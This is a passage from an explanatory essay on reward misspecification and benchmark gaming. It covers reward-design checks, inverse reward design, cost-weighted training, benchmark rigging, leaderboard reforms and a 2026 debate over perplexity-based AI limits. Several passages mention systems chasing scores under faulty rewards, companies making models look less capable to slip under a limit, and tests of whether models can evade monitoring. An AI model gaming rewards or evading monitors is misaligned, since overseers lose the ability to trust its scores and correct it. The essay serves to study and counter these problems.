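Most of these checks need no training run. To confirm a loophole, the designer calculates the total reward for what the system did, then for the same behaviour with the undesirable part taken out. If the worse version has the higher total, the fault is in the reward. Double counting can be harder to fix. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, but the first also covers injured pedestrians and the second also covers ordinary wear. Deleting either penalty would lose something, so the designer has to separate the overlapping part. The last check is needed because only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined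 closely fully described its task.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when a designer is tuning hints that are separate from the goal, or changing the goal itself after learning something about the task. For example, adding a penalty for sudden braking after seeing how roughly a test car stops improves the stated goal, but dropping the penalty to raise a benchmark score does not. The code looks much the same in both cases, so an outsider would have to know the designer's reason to tell them apart.

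### Comparing a person's ranking with the reward's

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the check on the order of outcomes into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks several behaviours from best to worst, and the designer ranks the same behaviours by the total reward each would earn. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

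coefficient = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs that tie only in the reward's ranking, and *Y* is the number that tie only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one example, a driving reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

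| Behaviour | Expected total | Place by reward | Place by a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Trip with a 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Certain crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs, and only one pair, the risky trip and staying parked, is in opposite orders, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6), or about 0.67. If the designer raises the crash penalty to 100, the risky trip's total falls to −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. But under this reward, a trip with a 5% chance of a crash still scores 4.5 points, compared with 0 for staying parked. A coefficient of 1 therefore shows agreement only on the behaviours compared. Muslimani and colleagues advise choosing behaviours that differ widely.

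The X-ray company could apply the same formula in an afternoon, without consulting the leaderboard. The hospital's doctors would rank System B first, System A second and the program that always answers "clear" last. With *c* = 10, the cost formula gives the same order and a coefficient of 1. With *c* = 1, the costs are 40 for System A, 50 for the program and 60 for System B. Only one of the three pairs then matches the doctors' order, so the coefficient drops to −0.33.

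Some hints leave the coefficient unchanged. One kind adds a bonus when the system moves to a more promising situation and subtracts it when the system leaves, so going round in circles gains nothing. Muslimani and colleagues prove that these hints don't affect the coefficient, provided all the behaviours compared start from the same situation and the task has no fixed end.

Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning took part in a test of the coefficient. The test used Hungry Thirsty, the small grid world in which many earlier participants had misstated the task. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours and repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw each one's coefficient, and 95% when a chart accompanied the coefficient. Participants also found the work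 less demanding when they had the coefficient.

The "expert" in this study was the task's own scoring rule. The researchers used it both to generate the ranking and to judge the participants' choices. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people find a reward that matches a given ranking. If a company took the ranking from a leaderboard, the coefficient would help it choose a reward that matches the leaderboard, including its faults.

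Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used a person's judgments instead. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and picked the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then set the eight weights of a reward function to match these preferences. Six of them could see the coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function agrees with the preferences. Systems trained on their reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for those of the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower workload.

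These groups are so small that a single participant could have changed the result considerably. One reward that always worked and four that never did would produce the reported 20% average and margin of error. The coefficient did not save much work either, since people who had it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. The reward function that comes with Lunar Lander succeeded every time.

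The researchers then trained reward functions directly on people's preferences, using a smooth version of the coefficient. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they trained one reward function on examples of timid driving. The resulting drivers had fewer collisions and left the track less often than drivers trained on the default reward, but they finished in worse positions. Someone who wants timid driving would consider this a success, even though a leaderboard of finishing positions would rank these drivers below the default ones.

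### What a written reward says about the goal

Designers can also question how well a reward function captures what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In its example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target, preferably by dirt paths rather than grass, and tests it on ground that has only dirt and grass. In use, the robot meets lava, which the reward function doesn't cover. If the robot follows the reward function literally, it may drive straight in.

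Their method considers many possible versions of what Alice wants. Each is a list of weights *w*, one for each feature of the ground. The probability of each version, given the reward she wrote, is

*P*(*w* | written reward) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and *P*(*w*) is how probable the version seemed beforehand. *φ* is a list of what the robot does in training under the written reward, such as how much grass it crosses, so *w*·*φ* is how good that behaviour would be if *w* were what Alice wanted. *β* is how skilled she is at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. A version of the goal therefore becomes more probable if the written reward leads to better training behaviour, by that version's standard, than the other rewards she could have written.

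Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards. One sends the robot on a detour round a lawn, which loses her 1 point for the extra time, and the other sends it straight across. She writes the first. Let *β* be 1, and suppose it seemed equally likely beforehand that she would lose 3 points or none if the robot crossed the grass. If she would lose 3, she would choose the detour with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or 88%. If she would lose none, the probability is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1), or 27%. Her choice therefore raises the probability that she minds the robot crossing the grass from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%.

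Neither route contains lava, so Alice's opinion of lava doesn't change what either route is worth, and a 50% chance that she would hate it stays at 50%. A robot that plans for the worst case among the plausible goals will therefore go around any lava.

In simulated grids, robots that used this method reliably avoided lava when they had a sensor for each kind of ground. Without a lava sensor they still often avoided it, but this became much harder when a program first sorted every square into the familiar types. The same caution makes a robot avoid good things it has never met, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would rather have it ask about unfamiliar things.

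Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not study leaderboards, but their reasoning can extend to them if we treat the benchmark like Alice's training ground. If a designer drops a penalty for sudden braking because the driving benchmark ignores comfort, the missing penalty is hardly any evidence that passengers don't mind sudden braking. An engineer who later adapts the car for a taxi company should treat comfort as an open question and ask the passengers.

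The method works less well where the benchmark does test something but weights it wrongly. It assumes that designers choose rewards that lead to good behaviour by the true standard, apart from random mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds the assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. A company that sets *c* to 1 to climb the X-ray leaderboard breaks the first assumption. Under the formula, its choice would count as evidence that the hospital considers a missed patient no worse than a false alarm. Competition for rank produces systematic errors by designers, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge their model leaves out.

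Asking the right people can correct this. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a program searches for new situations that would best settle what the designer wants. The current reward tends to fail in these situations, and the designer then revises it. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unfamiliar situations faster than other ways of choosing which situations to show the designer. An X-ray company could show doctors the images on which *c* = 1 and *c* = 10 lead to different answers. The doctors would have to answer from their medical judgement, because an engineer who wants first place would only confirm the wrong value of *c*.

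### Why a goal that works at first can do harm later

Even a careful designer will leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine what happens when a system keeps pursuing an incomplete goal. Their example is a service that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the overall value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement, which they find easiest to measure.

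The table follows one possible course under these rules.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated goal | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Performance on the stated goal improves throughout. Overall value also improves until midway, then falls below its starting level. A designer who checked the results early would have found that the goal was working.

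Here the damage is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the neglected qualities can fall far enough, pursuing any fixed incomplete goal eventually pushes the overall value below any given level. The proof requires that the qualities compete for limited resources and that going too far in any direction is impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for instance, when each further gain in a quality is worth less than the last. Like the economists' result about bonuses, the theorem does not apply when improving the measured qualities also improves the others.

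Regularly revising the goal can prevent the loss. At each review, a person names the qualities in which a little more effort would do the most good, given the current state. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, but diversity and well-being as soon as the system passes the midpoint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step then improves the outcome, if reviews are frequent enough for the system's speed and the system never wastes resources. If it might waste them, it could ruin a neglected quality for a negligible gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

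The result is a reason to distrust a goal that a designer sets once and pursues for years, as a long-lived benchmark encourages. Early gains in usefulness do not guarantee later ones. But whoever revises the goal has to see the qualities it neglects. A company that watches only its score would see only the table's fifth column and have no reason to change anything.

### Writing down why the goal changed

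Revising a goal works better if somebody remembers what it used to be and why it changed. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document for this purpose. A Reward Report describes what a system is supposed to optimize, and the system's designers update it while people use the system, whereas older forms of documentation describe a finished model or a dataset. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends the same approach for systems that do not use reinforcement learning.

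The form's six parts cover basic details, the purpose of the optimization, the people affected, the technical design, the tests and the plans for maintenance. Some of its questions address the problem of benchmarks. Designers must list the measures in the reward and any they used for tuning but left out of it. They must name other measures worth monitoring, such as differences in performance between groups of people, and explain why the reward omits them. They also state in advance what would lead them to reopen the report, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold. In an earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues wanted designers to also record the measures they had considered and rejected, so that courts and regulators could examine those choices.

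Gilbert, Lambert and their colleagues filled in a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, with help from the chatbot's designers. The report raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, who could veto its public use, and what output would make the company take it offline.

For the X-ray company, the log of changes might contain the line "*c* changed from 10 to 1 to improve leaderboard accuracy; doctors not consulted". An employee who has to write that may reconsider the change, and a hospital that reads it can ask the company about it. But the company could also write something vaguer. The proposal includes worked examples but no experiment on whether filling in the form changes what designers do, so its main value may be giving outsiders a written record to hold a company to.

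### When training on the true costs backfires

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that if the X-ray company asks doctors how bad each kind of error is and trains its system on their answers, the system can do worse by the doctors' own standard.

The researchers trained neural networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, and assumed that an error on an image with the disease matters 99 times as much as an error on an image without it. They trained one group of networks with this weighting. They trained the other with all errors counting equally, then applied the weighting to its predictions afterwards. They scored both groups by the weighted loss, where lower is better. Each figure is the average of five runs.

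| Condition | Trained with the weights | Trained neutrally, then adjusted | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (abnormal patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |

For every condition except infiltration, the worst neutral run beat the best weighted one. The benefit was smaller when the researchers counted final diagnoses, weighted in the same way. Diagnoses improved by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for a collapsed lung, but did not improve for the other two conditions.

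Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things that training does. It teaches the network to tell sick patients from healthy ones, and it teaches it which answer to give when it is unsure. Heavy weights are right for the second task but can weaken the first. If a network can tell only that a patient has a chance *q* of pneumonia, its best output under the weights is

99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

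The weighted network learns to output 92% for a patient whose real chance is 10%, and 99.9% for one whose real chance is 90%. It will sound the alarm for both, so learning to distinguish them reduces its loss by less. If a group of patients each seem to have a 50% chance, and the network learns to divide them into equal groups with chances of 10% and 90%, the standard neutral loss falls by 53% but the weighted loss falls by only 31%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, so the weighted loss provides less guidance towards the features that separate the two groups.

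The measurements are better supported than this explanation. Autor and colleagues note that the weights can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme, as they may be here, since pneumonia appears in only about 0.3% of their training images. But they found the same pattern in two sets of everyday photographs, where neutral training followed by adjustment cut the weighted loss by 15% and 27%.

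The adjustment afterwards is essential, because neutral training without it did worse than training with the weights. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the adjustment is simple. If missing a patient is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag an image whenever the chance of disease is above 1 / (1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% when *c* = 1 and about 9% when *c* = 10.

A training objective can therefore differ from the intended goal without being wrong. If the X-ray company trains with *c* = 1 and then sets the alarm at 9% for the hospital, it has done what the doctors wanted, possibly better than if it had trained with *c* = 10. It could also enter the same network in the accuracy contest with the alarm at 50%. The mistake would be to give the hospital the network with the alarm still at 50%. Someone who inspected only the training objective would miss that mistake, and might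 also accuse a company that had done nothing wrong.

This solution works only when the network's probabilities are reliable and the goal is just to weigh known kinds of error against each other. It cannot supply information that the labels never recorded, such as whether treatment would have helped. Autor and colleagues also do not address systems that make a sequence of decisions, such as self-driving cars. The nearest equivalent for those systems is Knox and colleagues' suggestion to start with a low crash penalty and raise it as the car improves, which works only if the designer finishes raising it.

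## Changing benchmarks so that rank rewards the intended goal

An X-ray company that agrees on its cost formula with doctors and keeps *c* at 10 can still lose first place to a rival that sets *c* to 1. Benchmark makers decide what a system has to do to rank first, though they cannot stop hospitals, investors and reviewers from rewarding first place. They can deduct points for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose, prepare all systems equally, combine tests differently, hide their questions, or publish the faults they find in them. Reviewers and universities can also reward something other than rank.

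### Training every model before the test

Designers practise for a benchmark because practice lifts them past rivals who have practised less. Tune-before-test takes away most of that advantage by giving every model the same practice:

1. The benchmark maker divides its questions into three sets, for training, validation and the final test.
2. It trains copies of each model on the same training questions, using several settings.
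3. For each model, it keeps the copy that does best on the validation questions.
4. It scores these copies on the test questions and ranks the models.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. They used three settings for each pairing of model and benchmark, which made 4,392 training runs. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how well the benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. For two benchmarks, τ is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

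On average, τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Two benchmarks typically ordered one in four pairs of models differently without the training, and one in eight with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately without the training, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

This is good evidence that unequal practice caused much of the disagreement, at least among small models. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which the training went wrong, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, which probably makes the average look somewhat better.

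Benchmarks can agree with each other and still reward the wrong goal. Under tune-before-test, the maker of the X-ray benchmark would retrain its copies of System A and System B for accuracy, in effect setting *c* to 1 in both. The company behind System B would then gain little by setting *c* to 1 itself, and could leave it at 10 in the version it sells. Designers would therefore have less reason to adopt the benchmark's goal, although the benchmark would still score systems by that goal.

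### How equal training could end the race

Chen and colleagues prove that enough common training can end the race in which designers keep outspending each other. The race stops when, for every model below first place,

cost of overtaking the next model up ≥ extra reward for the higher place

Common training raises the cost of overtaking, because each further step of training improves a model less when it has already been trained a lot. In the example of the two designers competing for a first place worth $1 million more than second, the second designer could overtake for $10,000 if there were no common training. Suppose the benchmark maker trains both models until overtaking would cost more than $1 million. The second designer's best choice is then to spend nothing, so the first has no need to defend its lead, and the better model ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only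 stable outcome, and that it remains stable if the benchmark maker trains the models for longer.

In Chen and colleagues' case study with Qwen2.5, the effort needed to change the order of the models rose from 18 extra steps to at least 384,668 once every model had received 3,000 steps of common training. They got the larger number by extending curves fitted to 3,000 steps of training more than a hundred times beyond their data, so only its rough size is informative. Whether that much extra training would deter a company depends on what a step costs and what the higher rank is worth.

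They also calculate that about four units of common training would be enough if a higher place were worth 1,000 units of effort. But the formula behind this leaves out a constant, so a benchmark maker shouldn't rely on such a small amount.

The theorem relies on the same assumptions as the original game, including that luck doesn't affect scores. It also assumes that a designer's own training and the benchmark maker's are interchangeable. A company with much better practice data than the benchmark maker might still gain by using its own.

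The method takes computing time, and a company that keeps its model private would have to let the benchmark maker train it. A more basic objection is that users receive the model without this training. Zhang and colleagues accept this and present their method as a complement to ordinary testing. A benchmark maker could publish both rankings, but if customers kept choosing models by the ordinary one, designers would have as much reason as before to train their models for the ordinary test.

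### Making first place depend on more of the tests

A designer may need to do well on only a few of the many tests in a benchmark to top its ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few by treating the tests as voters, the models as candidates, and training a model on a test's own questions as bribing a voter.

The number of bribes depends on how the benchmark maker combines the results. Suppose ten models take five tests. The best model scores 70 on every test, the worst scores 60 on every test, and the others fall in between. If the worst model's designer trains it on a test, its score on that test rises to 100. The third column of the table shows how many tests the designer must train on to reach first place. The last two columns show the median of this number across models on two real benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard,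 a set of reasoning tasks.

| Rule | Which model comes first | Example (5 tests) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The one with the highest average score | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Median | The one with the highest middle score | 3 | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | The one that equals or beats each rival on at least half of the tests | 3 | 29 | 12 |
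| Mean win rate | The one that beats the largest share of rivals, averaged over the tests | 5 | 44.5 | 22 |

When a benchmark ranks models by their mean score, huge gains on a few tests can make up for mediocre results on the rest. Ranking by mean win rate limits this, because a model can do no better than first on any test and so has to do well on most of them to rank highly. Gordienko and colleagues study cheating, but a designer who honestly specialises in a few tests would benefit from the mean in much the same way.

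The medians describe typical models, most of which have no realistic chance of first place. Among the strongest models on BIG-Bench Hard, mean win rate loses its advantage. When models are ranked by the mean, about 44 of the 4,507 could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority.

All these figures depend on the assumption that training on a test gives a model a perfect score on that test and never makes it worse at anything else, so real cheats would probably need to train on more tests. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the smallest set of tests to train on is computationally hard in general. This offers little protection, since they could solve the problem exactly for both real benchmarks with standard software.

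Mean win rate has faults too, since adding or removing one model can reverse the order of two others. This is partly why the makers of HELM, a collection of language model tests that first used mean win rate, chose mean scores for a new version in 2025. Pairwise majority avoids the problem but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No such cycle occurred at the top of either benchmark.

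Mean win rate also treats a half-point loss the same as a 50-point loss, so it is rarely suitable when large failures do serious harm. Unlike Haupt and colleagues' formula, none of the four rules weights tests by how much people value them.

### Leaderboards for users who disagree

Combining votes can hide disagreements between people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 60% of users rank six models, *a* to *f*, in alphabetical order and the other 40% rank them in reverse. An arena that fits the Bradley–Terry formula to their votes will put *a* first and *f* last. If people try only the top three models, the majority will find their favourite, but the minority will try only the three they like least.

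No one could detect this from the arena's vote percentages alone. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population whose votes split the same way on every pair of models, but in which everyone's favourite is in the top three.

Under a proposed condition called local stability, a list of the top *k* models fails if more than 1/*k* of users prefer some model off the list to every model on it. In the example, the list of *a*, *b* and *c* fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all three. Replacing *c* with *f* would fix it. An arena with this rule would give designers a reason to build for a large minority instead of making another model for the majority.

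Haghtalab and colleagues tested two methods of making such rankings on 20 models, with simulated users based on LM Arena's data. In some simulations, the ordinary ranking failed the condition at the top four and top five, but the new methods never did. However, the researchers built the simulated users around different kinds of request, so the test included some disagreement by design.

The best guarantee they can prove for rankings is far weaker: no more than about 64/*k* of users will prefer an excluded model. For a top-ten list, that limit is 640%, so it restricts nothing.

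The methods would also require several comparisons from each voter, chosen based on earlier answers, and the arena would have to assume that a voter's tastes stay the same from one request to the next. Voters would still be judging responses by first impressions.

### Hiding the questions and changing them

Once a benchmark maker publishes its list of tasks, designers know what they can neglect. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) considers a benchmark maker that instead scores each model on one task, drawn at random from a secret list. The designer's best strategy is to train for every task that might be on the list, giving more weight to the more likely ones. For example, if a car company suspects that the benchmark maker tests comfort, it has a reason to keep its penalty for sudden braking, even if the benchmark maker never thought of comfort.

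This works only to the extent that the designer's guesses match what society needs. A score on one task is also very noisy, so a real benchmark maker would use several tasks and repeat the test regularly. Designers would then gradually learn which tasks are on the list.

Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss to society, for a designer who starts with a good idea of what matters. As a share of the largest possible loss, the limit is

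4*m* / (*m* + *N*)

where *m* is the number of tasks the designer has seen in tests and *N* is the number of tasks that exist. With 100 tasks and five in each round, society loses at most 19% after one round and at most 92% after six. From the seventh round on, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. The actual loss may be much smaller.

Writing new questions for the same tasks makes memorising harder but doesn't stop designers from specialising in those tasks. To prevent specialising, the benchmark maker has to keep finding tasks it had overlooked.

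Good new questions also become more expensive. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that a question separates the leading models only if it is about as hard as they can manage and has not leaked. As models improve, fewer people can write such questions. Esposito and Zhang assume that costs rise ever faster, and they support this assumption with data on more than 1,000 professionals from the platform micro1, where evaluation work pays more when it needs more expert judgement.

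A private benchmark maker bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little. Esposito and Zhang therefore want public money for benchmarks. They would keep the current questions secret but make the procedures public and put them under independent governance.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Because SWE-bench's problems and tests were public, METR could ask maintainers about patches that passed the tests. With a secret benchmark, outsiders have to trust whoever runs it, which is difficult when a company runs the benchmark and its own models compete on it.

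### Publishing what is wrong with a test

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail. The audit trail would describe how people checked the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the benchmark maker did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

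Excluding a benchmark's faulty problems can change which model ranks first. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose Model A solves 400 problems, including 20 of the faulty ones, and Model B solves 395, including five of the faulty ones. Model A leads by 80% to 79% on the whole benchmark, but Model B leads by 93% to 91% on the 418 problems that remain when the faulty ones are removed. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual problems after either of its SWE-bench audits, so others cannot calculate this second score.

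Companies already mention some of these doubts in small print. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorization to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. It also reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark whose contents it did not disclose. Ganhotra would require an audit trail for internal benchmarks too.

An audit trail mainly helps buyers, and it changes what designers aim for only if buyers act on it. Ganhotra did not test whether they would. Audits also take a lot of labor, since several engineers have to review each problem.

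A benchmark can pass an audit and still be the wrong test. Even if the X-ray leaderboard had perfect labels, no leaks and a complete audit trail, System A would still win. Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions would be a better checklist here, because a hospital using them would have to ask whether the test cases represent its own patients and whether the scoring rule weights errors as its doctors would.

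Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that benchmarks are entering AI regulation, where faulty assumptions will be much harder to correct than in research.

### Rewarding ideas instead of scores

Even with a better benchmark, researchers still compete for rank. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that reviewers should judge papers by their ideas. Authors would propose how some part of a learning system works, predict a pattern that should appear if they are right, and design an experiment to look for it.

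Diaz-Rodriguez imagines a researcher who suspects that language models stick more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. The researcher tests this with 200 documents and a few older models, plus an older type of network in which the effect should not appear. A reviewer today might reject the paper for leaving out the newest models or not improving a score. Diaz-Rodriguez thinks larger models would add cost without making the idea clearer, and would exclude researchers who cannot afford them.

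One objection is that researchers can unconsciously design an experiment to confirm what they believe, whereas a shared benchmark is harder to skew in this way. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit predictions and controls can make such experiments as rigorous as benchmarks. This reply is reasonable if researchers commit to their predictions before they see the results.

Lotfi and colleagues worry about ideas that prove useful only later, often for something their inventors did not have in mind. Their examples include the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce convincing images by trying to fool another. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. It became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. However, the conference did accept the paper, so the example also counts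 against their argument.

Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to score papers in several ways, such as by novelty and benchmark results, and accept the best papers on each list. Conferences could choose by lottery among papers of similar quality. Lotfi and colleagues also call for long-term funding and for places to publish work that no benchmark can yet measure. They concede that nobody can observe the ideas lost because of benchmarks, and compare their case to protecting species without knowing which will matter.

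Reviewers need much longer to assess an idea than to check a score, however, and they may favour ideas from famous laboratories. DARPA's managers had similar trouble judging projects before they introduced contests. Lotfi and colleagues themselves note that reviewers often disagree, and that busy ones put too much weight on benchmark results.

Drawing lots limits favouritism among the papers in the draw, but somebody still has to decide which papers are good enough to enter. Accepting some papers for their ideas and others for their benchmark results seems safer than abolishing scores, because outsiders could still prove themselves with a good score. Neither change would affect companies much, because their rewards come from customers and investors.

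### A score as a limit on AI

In November 2026, AI companies began to argue about using a score to limit AI instead of to reward it. On 22 November, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not develop models beyond it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki hopes this first limit will lead to a shared framework for setting later ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal.

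Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in text it was not trained on. Companies usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower figure is better. On OpenAI's own program code, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the third model's to choosing among 2.1.

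Pachocki argues that models soon master ordinary benchmarks, while falling perplexity has kept bringing new abilities that nobody predicted. Zhang and colleagues' results lend this some support. Among the base models they tested, perplexity before extra training predicted benchmark scores afterward. But the models were small and all received the same extra training, and no company had a reason to distort the perplexity scores.

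Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that companies can make models much more capable through reinforcement learning without changing this measure. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with scores on a general index of ability that Anthropic uses internally:

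| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Pachocki's post acknowledges that perplexity misses some advances, including reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

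Kaplan also cited Goodhart's law and warned that the measure is easy to game. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is, the opposite of its incentive on an ordinary leaderboard. It could, for example, leave much of the available code out of pretraining, so that the model predicts code badly, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to program. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity on code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what OpenAI trained them on.

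A limit on pretraining could also lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which designers have to write reward functions and can easily write the wrong ones. Kaplan pointed out that faulty rewards at that stage can directly teach a model to chase scores.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doubts that different companies' perplexity scores are comparable, and Pachocki agrees that companies use different test data and training data. To make the scores comparable, companies would at least have to test on the same text and keep it out of training.

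Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Pachocki also wants measurements besides perplexity, so their positions are closer than they look. However, International Business Times notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would verify that a company had met the milestone. Kaplan suggests outside auditors who work inside the companies, where they could check both the scores and how the companies obtained them.
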